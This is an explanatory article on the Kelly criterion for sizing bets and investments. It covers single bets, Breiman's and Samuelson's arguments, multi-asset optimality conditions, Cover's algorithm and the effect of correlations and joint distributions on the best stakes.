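# Kelly portfolio allocation across correlated assets

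## Why a long-run investor might maximise the expected logarithm of wealth

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much wealth to risk on a favourable bet or investment when similar opportunities will recur many times. An investor who follows it chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and over a long enough run no other rule makes wealth grow faster. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956 as a result about communication channels. Card counters used it at blackjack in the 1960s, and investors adopted it later. With several correlated assets, the investor has to choose all the positions together because a gain on one can offset a loss on another. But a single bet is enough to show where the logarithm comes from and why economists argued over it.

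### A coin in the bettor's favour

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, so each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average. Staking everything on every toss maximises expected wealth, but the bettor will almost certainly go broke. The chance of surviving even ten tosses is 0.6%, because all ten must land heads. Staking the smallest amount possible minimises both the chance of ruin and the expected gain. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who brought Kelly's rule to blackjack, calls these policies "bold" and "timid" in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) and finds both unattractive. Kelly's rule sets a stake between the two.

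Suppose the bettor stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f, so after n tosses with W heads and L tails

X_n = X_0 (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the growth per toss that the bettor actually achieved:

(1/n) log(X_n / X_0) = (W/n) log(1 + f) + (L/n) log(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, the share of heads W/n settles at the probability of heads, p. With q = 1 − p, the right-hand side settles at

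g(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f).

This is the growth rate, the expected natural logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes in one period. Its slope is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), which falls as f rises and equals zero only at f = p − q. For this coin, the best stake is 60% − 40% = 20% of wealth. The growth rate is then 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2% a toss, which doubles wealth roughly every 34 tosses.

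For a bettor who starts with $1, a hundred tosses work out as follows.

| Stake f | Growth rate per toss | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails | Expected wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 30% | 1.5% | $4.37 | $339 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | ruin | $0 | $83 million |

Raising the stake from 20% to 40% increases expected wealth more than fortyfold but turns the ordinary outcome from a sevenfold gain into a loss. A few runs with far more than 60 heads end in enormous fortunes that pull up the average, but most bettors never see one. The growth rate falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. If a bettor keeps staking more than that, their wealth shrinks towards zero with probability 1, even though each bet is favourable.

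### Why the logarithm, and why a fixed fraction

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, justified using the logarithm on the grounds that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", not by how the gambler values money. When a gambler reinvests, each round multiplies his wealth by some factor. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so the law of large numbers applies and determines the long-run result. Kelly contrasts this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return.

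Log wealth after n tosses is log X_0 plus one term per toss, and the expected value of each term depends only on the fraction staked on that toss. The best fraction therefore doesn't depend on present wealth, past luck or the number of tosses left. It is the same for every toss because the odds are the same. If the probabilities change from toss to toss, the bettor uses each toss's own p − q.

Henry Latané brought the rule into finance independently of Kelly, according to *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (Ziemba and MacLean, 2011). In *Criteria for Choice Among Risky Ventures* (1959), Latané treated it as a "subgoal" that a portfolio manager could pursue without first measuring anybody's taste for risk. He worked with the geometric mean of the factors by which wealth changes. The logarithm of that mean is the growth rate, so the geometric mean and the growth rate rank portfolios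 identically.

### From coins to assets

A share, unlike an even-money bet, can gain and lose different amounts. If each dollar invested gains b with probability p and loses a with probability q, Thorp gives the best fraction of wealth to invest as f = (bp − aq)/(ab), the expected gain divided by the product of the possible gain and loss. If an asset is equally likely to rise 20% or fall 10% in a year, its expected gain is 5% and f = 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.

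A fraction of 2.5 requires leverage, or borrowing to invest. An investor with $100 would hold $250 of the asset, owe $150, and end the year with $150 or $75. When the fraction is below 1, the remainder stays in cash, a riskless deposit that pays the risk-free rate (zero in these examples). The coin bettor with $100, for example, stakes $20 and keeps $80 in cash. A negative fraction means selling short. The investor borrows a share, sells it for $100, and later buys one back to return. The investor gains $10 if the price has fallen to $90 but loses $30 if it has risen to $130, and the possible loss has no limit. Thorp pointed to credit and short selling when critics insisted that a bettor can lose only the amount of the bet.

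Variance measures how widely returns scatter, as the average squared deviation from the mean. The asset above returns 15 percentage points more or less than its mean of 5%, so its variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 15%. Covariance measures how two assets' returns move together, as the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose a second asset has the same two possible returns and moves in the same direction as the first in three years out of four. The product is 0.0225 in those three years and −0.0225 in the fourth, so the covariance is 0.01125. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which is 0.5 here on a scale from −1 to 1.

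Variance lowers a reinvesting investor's growth rate. As a rough rule, the growth rate is the mean return less half the variance. A 20% stake on the coin has a mean return of 4% and a variance of 0.0384, so the rule gives a growth rate of 2.1%, compared with the true 2.0%. *Geometric Mean Approximations* (online 2009) recounts that Latané's 1959 paper contained an approximation of this kind, using only the mean and variance.

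### Breiman's two results

Kelly had compared only gamblers who each keep to a fixed fraction, and he said that theorems about other strategies remained to be proved. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, supplied them for repeated independent bets on the same terms, with the rival free to vary the stake according to everything that has happened so far. In Thorp's statement, the investor who maximises expected log wealth has two advantages:

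- With probability 1, the ratio of this investor's wealth to the wealth of anyone following an "essentially different" strategy grows without limit.
- The expected time to reach a fixed goal is asymptotically least. As the goal gets more distant, the ratio of this investor's expected time to the shortest achievable expected time tends to 1.

Thorp approximates the expected time to reach a distant goal by dividing the logarithm of the goal, as a multiple of starting wealth, by the growth rate. Multiplying wealth a thousandfold on the 60% coin takes about 343 tosses at a 20% stake and 459 at a 10% stake.

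Under Breiman's condition, a rival strategy is "essentially different" if its expected shortfall in log growth relative to Kelly, summed over all tosses, is infinite. The ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's then goes to infinity. Every other fixed fraction meets the condition because its expected shortfall is the same on each toss. A bettor who stakes 10% for the first thousand tosses and 20% thereafter does not meet it, even though she will typically remain behind by a factor of about 160 permanently.

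Breiman compared fortunes directly because fortunes with the same long-run growth rate can still differ greatly. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, imagine two gamblers whose fortunes after n rounds are 1 and e^√n. Both have a long-run growth rate of zero, but after 10,000 rounds the second is richer by a factor of e^100.

### Samuelson's objection and Thorp's reply

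Economists usually describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of final wealth, and assume that the person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth is a Kelly bettor by definition. The economist Paul Samuelson rejected the idea that everyone else should bet the same way given enough rounds. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011 reprint of a 1971 paper), he traces the mistake to the law of large numbers. The log maximiser will almost certainly end up richer, but this does not imply that the same strategy has the higher expected utility for someone with a different utility function.

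The coin shows how far the two can come apart. A bettor whose utility is the square root of wealth does best to stake 5/13 of it, about 38%, which is just short of the point where growth stops. Her best stake is the same for one toss as for a million, because the expected square root of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected square roots, and so each toss poses the same problem again. Over 1,000 tosses a 20% bettor finishes ahead of her with a probability above 99%. She would still be wrong to switch. After 100 tosses from a start of $1, her expected utility is 7.1, against 4.4 at a 20% stake, and the ratio widens with every further toss. The rare runs in which she wins are worth that much to her. (A bettor whose utility is −1/wealth departs in the other direction and stakes about 10%.)

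In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 paper reprinted as Samuelson (2011), Samuelson conceded that the log maximiser will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, agreed with him that the inference is false. Thorp had already noted that a bettor who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything. He recommended maximising expected log wealth to investors who want either of Breiman's two results, since the rule achieves both. He thought the rule suited most institutional portfolio managers, wealthy families who spend little of what they own, and people with a set target such as becoming a millionaire. He said it would be inappropriate for investors with other goals.

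Samuelson's second objection was that ranking strategies by which is more likely to end ahead can produce a cycle. Thorp illustrates this with three dice: one has a 3 on every face, one has four 4s and two 1s, and one has two 5s and four 2s. The second usually beats the first, the third usually beats the second, and the first usually beats the third. Thorp answered that a cycle cannot arise when each win is almost certain, as it is in Breiman's limit. An approximate version holds over a finite number of rounds. If A beats B with probability 1 − ε₁, and B beats C with probability 1 − ε₂, then A beats C with probability at least 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂). Thorp's answer therefore works to the extent that ε₁ and ε₂ are small, which takes many rounds.

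### What remains in dispute

People still argue about whether an investor who has not already chosen growth as a goal has any reason to pursue it, but they do not dispute the theorems. Kelly himself granted that, if the game stops after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, once wrote that over long horizons an investor of Samuelson's type acts absurdly. Thorp, though he favoured the log rule, called Markowitz's position unreasonable. Markowitz later made a milder claim, which Ziemba (2016) quotes with approval in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. If one portfolio overtakes another at some date and stays ahead for ever, it is fair to say that it does better in the long run, but an investor with a finite life may still have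 reason to hold the other.

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) revived the argument by deriving the logarithm from the growth a single investor experiences over time, without appealing to the investor's preferences, though the resulting formula is the same as for logarithmic utility. This is a more general version of Kelly's original reason, and it does not seem to answer the square-root bettor, who knows her growth over time and prefers something else. In an experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), people behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and roughly linear utility when gains added. This is evidence about how people choose, whereas Thorp had offered the rule as a way to reach a stated goal and had complained of critics who read it as a description of behaviour.

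The Kelly stake can take many bets to pull ahead of a smaller one. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the Kelly stake of 20% has about a 70% chance of leading a 10% stake after 100 tosses and a 94% chance after 1,000. Pulling ahead takes far longer when the edge is smaller. Thorp calculates that with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the Kelly stake of 2% leads a 1% stake by only half a standard deviation after 10,000 tosses, which gives it about a 69% chance of being ahead.

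An investor can lose money even over a long series of favourable bets. Ziemba reports a simulation of 1,000 investors who each started with $1,000 and made 700 Kelly-sized bets, with an expected gain of 14% on every dollar staked. The median investor finished with about $17,000, and 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 did not finish ahead, and one was left with only $18. Ziemba says the $18 result proves that Samuelson was right about the possible losses, but he still recommends the rule, with smaller stakes for investors who could not bear such a result.

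## Choosing all the positions together

An investor with several assets has to pick a fraction for each of them at once. Suppose there are k risky assets, cash earns the risk-free rate r, and asset i returns R_i over the period. The investor puts a fraction f_i of wealth into asset i and leaves the rest in cash. Each dollar becomes 1 + r plus, for every asset, its fraction times its excess return, which is its return minus the risk-free rate. The growth rate is

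g(f_1, …, f_k) = E log(1 + r + Σ f_i (R_i − r)),

where E is the expected value over every combination of returns that the assets might have in the same period. Thorp wrote this in 1971 as a sum with one term per combination. Each term is the probability of the combination times the logarithm of the factor by which it changes wealth.

The growth rate is a concave function of the fractions. If an investor splits wealth between two allocations, the mixture's growth rate is at least the corresponding average of their growth rates. For any one combination of returns, the factor in brackets is linear in the fractions, so its logarithm is concave. The growth rate is an average of these logarithms, and an average of concave functions is also concave. A search therefore cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Tepelyan and Lam (2026) add in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling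 Laws* that exactly one portfolio is best if no asset duplicates a mix of the others and no portfolio can beat cash without some risk of falling short of it.

The factor in brackets must be positive for every combination that can occur. If some combination, however unlikely, would wipe the investor out, repeating the allocation leads to ruin with probability 1, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The Kelly rule therefore excludes any allocation that could lose everything.

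### Why separate bets do not add up

Suppose a bettor can bet on five of the 60% coins at once. The Kelly stake on one coin is 20%, so five separate Kelly stakes use up all the money, and the bettor loses everything if all five coins land tails, which happens in about one round in a hundred. The best stake on each coin is about 16.5%, which leaves 17% of wealth in cash. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (2008) gives the general rule that when M identical even-money games are played at once, the stake on each must be below 1/M.

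The stakes affect each other because a loss matters more to a log investor who has also lost elsewhere. With two independent coins, the best stake on each is e/(1 + e²), where e is the edge p − q. For the 60% coin that is 19.2%, compared with 20% for a single coin. With an edge of 2% the reduction is negligible. *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* (2026) finds the same pattern for independent events in general, with a reduction roughly proportional to the cube of the edge. Sizing each bet separately is a decent approximation when the edges are small, the bets are independent and the total stake is modest. It fails badly for two coins that always land the same way, since two 20% stakes then amount to a 40% stake on one coin.

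Betting on several events at once gives lower growth than betting on them in turn, even with the best stakes. Five coins tossed one after another give a total growth of 10.1%, but tossed together they give at most 9.2%, because the bettor can't adjust each stake to the wealth left by the last toss. The same paper cites a proof by Grant, Johnstone and Kwon that this difference disappears if the bettor can also buy parlays, which are tickets that pay only if several chosen outcomes all happen. A parlay in effect restakes the winnings from one event on the next.

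### The optimality conditions

Now suppose the investor neither borrows nor sells short. We can treat cash as another asset and describe the portfolio by nonnegative weights b_i that sum to 1. Let X_i be the price relative of asset i, its price at the end of the period divided by its price at the start. One dollar becomes b·X = Σ b_i X_i, and the growth rate is E log(b·X).

To test whether b is the best portfolio, move a small share λ of wealth out of it and into asset i. This multiplies the investor's final wealth by

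1 + λ (X_i/(b·X) − 1).

For small λ the logarithm of this is close to λ (X_i/(b·X) − 1), so the growth rate changes by about λ (E[X_i/(b·X)] − 1). If b is the best portfolio, no such move can raise the growth rate, and so

E[X_i/(b·X)] ≤ 1 for every asset.

The average of these numbers, using the portfolio's own weights, is E[(b·X)/(b·X)] = 1. Since none of them exceeds 1, the expectation must be exactly 1 for each asset in the portfolio, and it is at most 1 for the rest. Algoet and Cover (1988) explain in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* that these conditions are also sufficient because the growth rate is concave, so if no small move improves it, no large one does.

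Take a market with two assets. Cash earns nothing, and a stock either doubles or halves each period with equal chance. With a weight b in the stock, a dollar becomes 1 + b or 1 − b/2, and the growth rate is

½ log(1 + b) + ½ log(1 − b/2) = ½ log(1 + b/2 − b²/2).

The growth rate is highest at b = 1/2, at ½ log 1.125 = 0.059, or about 5.9% a period. Neither asset grows by itself, since cash keeps the same value and a doubling of the stock cancels a halving. The growth comes from restoring the half-and-half split every period, which makes the investor sell some stock after it doubles and buy some after it halves.

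The answer satisfies the conditions. The portfolio turns a dollar into $1.50 or $0.75, so the expectation is ½ (2/1.5) + ½ (0.5/0.75) = 1 for the stock and ½ (1/1.5) + ½ (1/0.75) = 1 for cash.

The same test shows whether another asset is worth adding. Suppose a second stock gains 40% whenever the first doubles and loses 25% whenever it halves. Held alone, the second stock grows at 2.4% a period, while the first doesn't grow. But the second stock's expectation in the test is 0.967, so it gets no money. A mix of 40% in the first stock and 60% in cash gains the same 40% and loses only 20%. If a new asset's returns are independent of everything in the portfolio, and the portfolio includes some cash, the asset is worth adding if and only if its expected return is higher than the risk-free rate. Its volatility then affects how much to buy but not whether to buy any.

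### Rivals measured in units of Kelly wealth

The conditions also limit what any other portfolio can do. If a rival holds weights a, the expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly investor's after one period is

E[(a·X)/(b·X)] = Σ a_i E[X_i/(b·X)] ≤ Σ a_i = 1.

A rival who holds only the double-or-halve stock ends the period with 4/3 or 2/3 of the Kelly investor's wealth, which averages exactly 1. The average is 1 even though the rival's expected wealth grows by 25% a period and the Kelly investor's by only 12.5%. The rival gains when the Kelly investor also gains, so dividing by the Kelly investor's larger wealth shrinks the rival's gains.

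Algoet and Cover extended the bound to any number of periods and to rivals who change their portfolios over time. They also let returns depend on the past, so the Kelly investor must choose the best portfolio each period using what is known by then. The expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly investor's still never exceeds 1. The chance that a rival is ever λ times as rich as the Kelly investor is therefore at most 1/λ, so nobody has more than a 10% chance of ever being ten times as rich. Unlike Breiman's results, this holds from the first period. A rival can have an expected ratio of 1 and still be almost certain to end up poorer. The all-stock investor's expected ratio is always 1, but after 100 periods with 50 doublings and 50 halvings, the Kelly investor is 361 times as rich.

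In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (2011 reprint of a 1980 paper), Robert Bell and Thomas Cover used the inequality to solve a game in which two investors each try to end a single period with more money than the other. Each player starts with $1 and, before choosing a portfolio, may swap it for any fair gamble, meaning a random amount that is never negative and averages at most $1. Holding the Kelly portfolio without gambling first is a poor strategy, because an opponent could take a gamble that turns $1 into $1.01 with probability 99% and into nothing otherwise, then hold the same portfolio and win 99% of the time.

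The solution is to swap the dollar for a random amount spread evenly between $0 and $2, and then buy the Kelly portfolio with it. Let V be the opponent's final wealth divided by what $1 in the Kelly portfolio would have become. The opponent wins if the random amount is below V, which has probability at most V/2. Since V averages at most 1, the opponent's chance of winning is at most one half, whatever gamble and portfolio they choose.

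Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, generalised this to any contest whose payoff never falls as the ratio of one player's wealth to the other's rises. The right gamble depends on the payoff, and for some payoffs the players should not gamble at all, but the right portfolio is always Kelly's. This remains true over many periods, and a player who has fallen behind gains nothing by switching portfolios to catch up. They concluded that "there is no essential conflict between good short-term and long-run performance". They also thought the result partly answered Samuelson's worry about cycles, since no portfolio beats Kelly's when portfolios are compared by expected ratio.

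This argument does support the Kelly portfolio in the short run, but it applies to investors who care about their wealth relative to someone else's. An investor whose utility is the square root of her own wealth should instead put everything into the stock in the double-or-halve market, even though the stock's growth rate is zero. *Single-Period Portfolio Selection via Information Projection* (Yang and Gastpar, 2026) gives the optimality conditions for such investors. Her conditions have the same form as Kelly's, except that they divide each payoff by the square root of the portfolio's payoff and then rescale.

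### Finding the weights

With more than a few assets there is usually no formula for the best weights. Cover published a simple algorithm in 1984. It starts from any portfolio with some money in every asset and repeatedly replaces each weight by

b_i × E[X_i/(b·X)].

The new weights sum to 1 without any adjustment. The new weight of asset i is the share of wealth it would make up, on average, at the end of the period if the investor started with the old weights and did not trade. Assets whose share grows on average therefore get more money.

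In the double-or-halve market, suppose the stock starts with a weight of 0.25. The portfolio turns a dollar into $1.25 or $0.875, so the stock's multiplier is ½ (2/1.25) + ½ (0.5/0.875) = 1.086, and its weight rises to 0.271. The multiplier for cash is 0.971, so its weight falls from 0.75 to 0.729.

| Steps taken | Weight of the stock | Growth rate | Upper bound on the best growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
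| 0 | 0.250 | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 0.271 | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 0.412 | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Limit | 0.500 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The best portfolio's growth rate is at most the current growth rate plus the logarithm of the largest multiplier. The investor can use this upper bound to decide when to stop.

Every step raises the growth rate until the weights stop changing. *Convergence Rate Analysis of the Multiplicative Gradient Method for PET-Type Problems* (2021) gives Cover's proof in a few lines. Write b′ for the new weights. The new portfolio's payoff divided by the old one's is an average of the ratios b′_i/b_i, in which each asset counts according to its share of the old portfolio's final wealth. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Taking expectations then shows that the growth rate rises by at least

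Σ b′_i log(b′_i/b_i).

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of weights differ. It is positive unless the two sets are identical.

The drawback is that the algorithm converges slowly. In the example, each step after the tenth closes only about a ninth of the remaining gap to 0.5. Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, recover the known guarantee that the shortfall in growth falls roughly in proportion to 1/T after T steps. They also explain that textbook gradient methods have no such guarantee here because the standard proofs require a limit on the function's slope or curvature, and both are unlimited for the logarithm as wealth approaches zero. Some alternatives are faster in practice. *A General Convergence Result for Mirror Descent with Armijo Line Search* (2018) tested a method that picks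 a suitable step size each time, using New York Stock Exchange data from 1985 to 2010. After one second of computing, the method had found a portfolio that earned more than twice the wealth of the one found by Cover's algorithm.

Cover's algorithm handles only non-negative weights that sum to 1. An investor with other constraints can use a general convex solver, as AMPL's *Optimal Growth Portfolios with Risk Aversion* demonstrates. The investor lists the scenarios, and for each scenario t the program adds a variable q_t whose exponential must not exceed the portfolio's payoff in that scenario. The solver maximises the average of the q_t, weighted by probability if the scenarios are not equally likely. At the maximum, each q_t equals the logarithm of the payoff. The limit on each q_t is an exponential cone constraint, which solvers can handle efficiently.

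Further restrictions can be added as constraints. Requiring every risky weight to be at least zero rules out short sales, and requiring the risky weights to sum to at most 1 rules out borrowing. Raising that limit to 2 lets investors hold risky assets worth up to twice their wealth, if they can borrow at the rate that cash earns. The problem remains concave as long as any mix of two permitted portfolios is also permitted. Bell and Cover's inequality also still holds in that case, so the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the best permitted portfolio's wealth is at most 1 for every rival under the same restrictions.

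The number of scenarios can still be a problem. Twenty-four simultaneous win-or-lose bets have about 17 million joint outcomes, which Tepelyan and Lam put near the practical limit for direct calculation. For independent bets, they avoid listing the outcomes by writing the logarithm as an integral of exponentials. The expected exponential of a sum of independent payoffs is a product with one factor per bet, so the work grows in proportion to the number of bets, and they can solve problems with hundreds of them. This method isn't available when the bets depend on one another.

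### Why the best portfolio often holds few assets

Laureti, Medo and Zhang (2007), in *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios*, found that a Kelly investor who cannot borrow or sell short often holds only a few assets, even with a thousand profitable ones to choose from. They call this condensation. In their model cash earns nothing, the assets are uncorrelated, and the logarithm of each asset's price relative has a normal distribution whose mean m and variance D the investor knows. The model requires the bans on borrowing and short sales because a price can fall almost to zero or rise without limit within one period, so anyone who borrows or sells short could lose everything before the next chance to trade.

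The optimality conditions show how condensation happens with two assets. If the investor holds only asset 1, then b·X = X_1, and asset 2 stays out as long as E[X_2/X_1] ≤ 1. In this model that means

m_1 − m_2 ≥ (D_1 + D_2)/2.

Suppose both assets have a standard deviation of 10% a year, so that each D is 0.01, and m_1 is 10%. Asset 2 then gets no money unless m_2 is above 9%. Even an independent asset with a mean of 8.9% is left out, because this investor has already put everything into asset 1 and would have to take money out of it to buy asset 2. The same asset would be an excellent addition for someone with spare cash or the ability to borrow.

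With many assets of equal variance, the investor ranks them by m and adds them from the top, as long as the next one's m, plus D divided by the number already held, exceeds the average m of those held. If the means of N assets spread evenly over a range of width w, and all the assets are profitable, the portfolio typically holds about √(2ND/w) of them. With 1,000 assets, means between 0 and 10% and a variance of 0.01, it holds about 14. Quadrupling the number of assets available only doubles the number held. If a few assets have means far above the rest, the portfolio often holds just one. These counts depend on the investor knowing each mean exactly, since a difference of one percentage point can determine whether an asset gets all the money or none.

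A portfolio can also hold few assets even with cash left over. AMPL ran its solver on daily prices from June 2019 to June 2022 for twelve American shares and four stock indices. It banned short sales and borrowing and added a constraint to limit large losses. The solution put 58% into Apple and 19% into Caterpillar, left 23% in cash, and put nothing into the other fourteen. Twelve of those fourteen rose over the period, and Microsoft rose more than Caterpillar. A likely reason for leaving out Microsoft is that its price tended to move with Apple's. The ban on borrowing cannot explain the omissions, because the investor still had cash.

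## Why the whole joint distribution matters, not only the correlations

Assets that rise and fall together do little to offset each other's losses, so a Kelly investor puts less into each of them. Thorp calculated the best stakes for two favourable coins whose tosses may be correlated. If each lands heads 55% of the time, the best stake on each can be anywhere from 5% to almost 50% of wealth, depending only on how often the two coins match. The correlation is enough to find that stake for two coins, but for three coins, or for shares that can crash, the investor needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of returns in the same period.

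### Two coins that depend on each other

Suppose each coin pays even money and lands heads with probability (1 + m)/2, so its edge is m. If both land tails with probability c, both must land heads with probability c + m. The best stakes are equal because the coins are interchangeable. Samuelson (1967) proved that any risk-averse investor should divide a fixed total equally among interchangeable investments, even if they depend on one another.

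With a stake of f on each coin, two heads multiply wealth by 1 + 2f and two tails multiply it by 1 − 2f. When the coins differ, the win pays for the loss and wealth stays the same. The growth rate is

g(f) = (c + m) log(1 + 2f) + c log(1 − 2f),

and it is highest at

f = m / (2(2c + m)).

The two stakes amount to a single bet of size 2f that wins or loses only when the coins match, which happens with probability 2c + m. The bettor's edge in those rounds is m/(2c + m). This is also the best value of 2f, because the Kelly stake on an even-money bet equals the edge.

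The correlation between the coins is (4c − (1 − m)²)/(1 − m²). With m = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Chance of two tails | Best stake on each coin | Growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 20% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| −0.5 | 8% | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| Close to −0.82 | Close to 0 | Close to 50% | Close to 6.9% |

At a correlation of 1, the coins act as one coin, and the bettor splits the usual stake between them, m/2 on each. At zero correlation, the stake on each coin is m/(1 + m²), as before for independent coins. (Thorp's printed table gives c as (1 − m²)/4 in this case, but his formula for the correlation requires (1 − m)²/4.) The correlation cannot fall below −(1 − m)/(1 + m), because two coins that each land heads more than half the time must sometimes land heads together. As the correlation approaches that limit,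 the best stake on each coin approaches 1/2.

Thorp cites an estimate of 0.5 for the correlation between two blackjack hands played at the same table against the same dealer. A card counter with a small edge who plays both hands should then bet about two-thirds as much on each as on a single hand, so the total stake rises by only about a third.

### Hedging

When c is zero, at least one coin lands heads every time, so the bettor never loses money, and wins on both coins in 10% of rounds. If the bettor can use only their own money, they should stake all of it, half on each coin. If they can borrow freely, there is no best stake, because the growth rate m log(1 + 2f) keeps rising with f. But if two tails are possible, however rarely, each stake must stay below one half to avoid ruin.

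Hedging means combining positions so that gains on one offset losses on another. Thorp's example of a perfect hedge is a pair of bets that each return m + 1 or m − 1 per dollar and always move in opposite directions. Betting f on each earns 2mf every time, so the investor should bet as much as possible.

A close real-world equivalent is to buy one security and sell short another that is worth the same but costs more. In 1983, shortly before the telephone company AT&T split up, Thorp's partnership bought $330 million of its existing shares and sold short $332.5 million of shares in the companies that would replace it, a new AT&T and seven regional telephone companies. Both sides were claims on the same businesses, so a gain on one would offset a loss on the other. The partnership stood to keep the $2.5 million difference, less its costs. That was under 1% of the position, so the trade was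 worth doing only on a large scale.

The right size for a hedge depends heavily on how it might fail. Suppose a hedge gains 1% in 99 trials out of 100 and loses 20% in the other. The Kelly formula for unequal gains and losses gives a best position of 3.95 times the investor's wealth. If the rare loss is 50% instead, the best position falls to 0.98 times wealth.

### How many independent assets a portfolio is worth

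Most shares are positively correlated, so adding more of them reduces risk less than the number of names suggests. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, measured this by asking how many uncorrelated assets would do the same job. Suppose an investor splits money equally among M assets that each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation C. The variance of the portfolio is

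σ² (1 + (M − 1)C)/M.

An equal split among n uncorrelated assets has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = M/(1 + (M − 1)C),

which Medo and colleagues call the effective portfolio size. They show that, if returns are small, a Kelly investor puts the same total into M correlated assets as into n uncorrelated ones. Thorp's two coins with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent coins, so the total stake should be about 13.3%, compared with 10% on one coin. This agrees with the exact answer in the table.

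n never exceeds 1/C, however many assets the investor adds. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand assets are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The 30 shares in the Dow Jones index had an average correlation of 0.32 in daily returns between April 2004 and December 2007, which makes them equivalent to 2.9 independent shares. As a check, Medo and colleagues divided the average variance of the shares by the variance of the index and got 3.3. An investor can diversify better by giving more weight to shares that are less correlated with the rest.

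Underestimating correlation reduces growth much more than overestimating it. Take ten coins that each land heads 55% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. They provide as much diversification as 3.6 independent coins, and the best total stake is about 35% of wealth. A bettor who thinks the coins are independent stakes about 90%, which is more than twice the Kelly amount. Growth stops at roughly twice the Kelly amount. Medo and colleagues found that wrongly assuming zero correlation can make an investor's wealth shrink, whereas a similar error in the other direction reduces growth only mildly.

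The effective size also changes over time. One study period covers twenty Dow shares from 1973 to 2008, using one-year windows. Their effective size fell to about two around the crash of October 1987 and reached nearly seven in 1994. An investor who relied on the 1994 figure in a year like 1987 would have held far too many shares.

### Three coins with the same correlations

Correlations describe assets two at a time. If three coins each land heads 60% of the time and any two of them are independent, every correlation is zero, but a bettor still can't tell how often all three will land tails. The table compares three possibilities.

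| | 3 heads | 2 heads | 1 head | 0 heads | Best stake on each | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 21.6% | 43.2% | 28.8% | 6.4% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Never all tails | 28.0% | 24.0% | 48.0% | 0% | 26.8% | 7.2% |
| All tails twice as often | 15.2% | 62.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 15.9% | 5.2% |

In each row, any pair of coins lands heads together 36% of the time, as independent coins would. Someone who recorded the coins only in pairs could not tell the rows apart. But if the coins never all land tails, the worst outcome is to lose two bets and win one, so the bettor can safely stake much more. If all three land tails in 12.8% of rounds, the bettor loses all three stakes twice as often as with independent coins, and should stake less.

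A rule that uses only the average returns and the average products of pairs of returns gives the same stake in every row. *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets* (Byrnes and Barnett, 2018) derives such a rule from the exact optimality conditions, which need the full joint distribution, by replacing 1/(1 + x) with 1 − x, where x is the portfolio's return. For these coins, the rule gives a stake of 0.2/1.08, or 18.5%, on each.

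That is almost right for independent coins. If the coins never all land tails, it gives a growth rate of 6.6% instead of the best possible 7.2%. If they all land tails twice as often as independent coins would, it gives 5.0% instead of 5.2%. These losses are small for stakes so far from the best ones, because the growth rate changes slowly near its peak.

The missing information appears when the logarithm is written as a series:

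log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

The average of x depends on the mean returns, and the average of x² also depends on the variances and correlations. The average of x³ depends on products of three returns at a time, which a table of correlations doesn't contain. This term hardly matters when x is small. For a 1% move, x² is one ten-thousandth and x³ is one millionth. But the coin bettor can gain or lose more than half their wealth in one round, which makes x³ too large to ignore.

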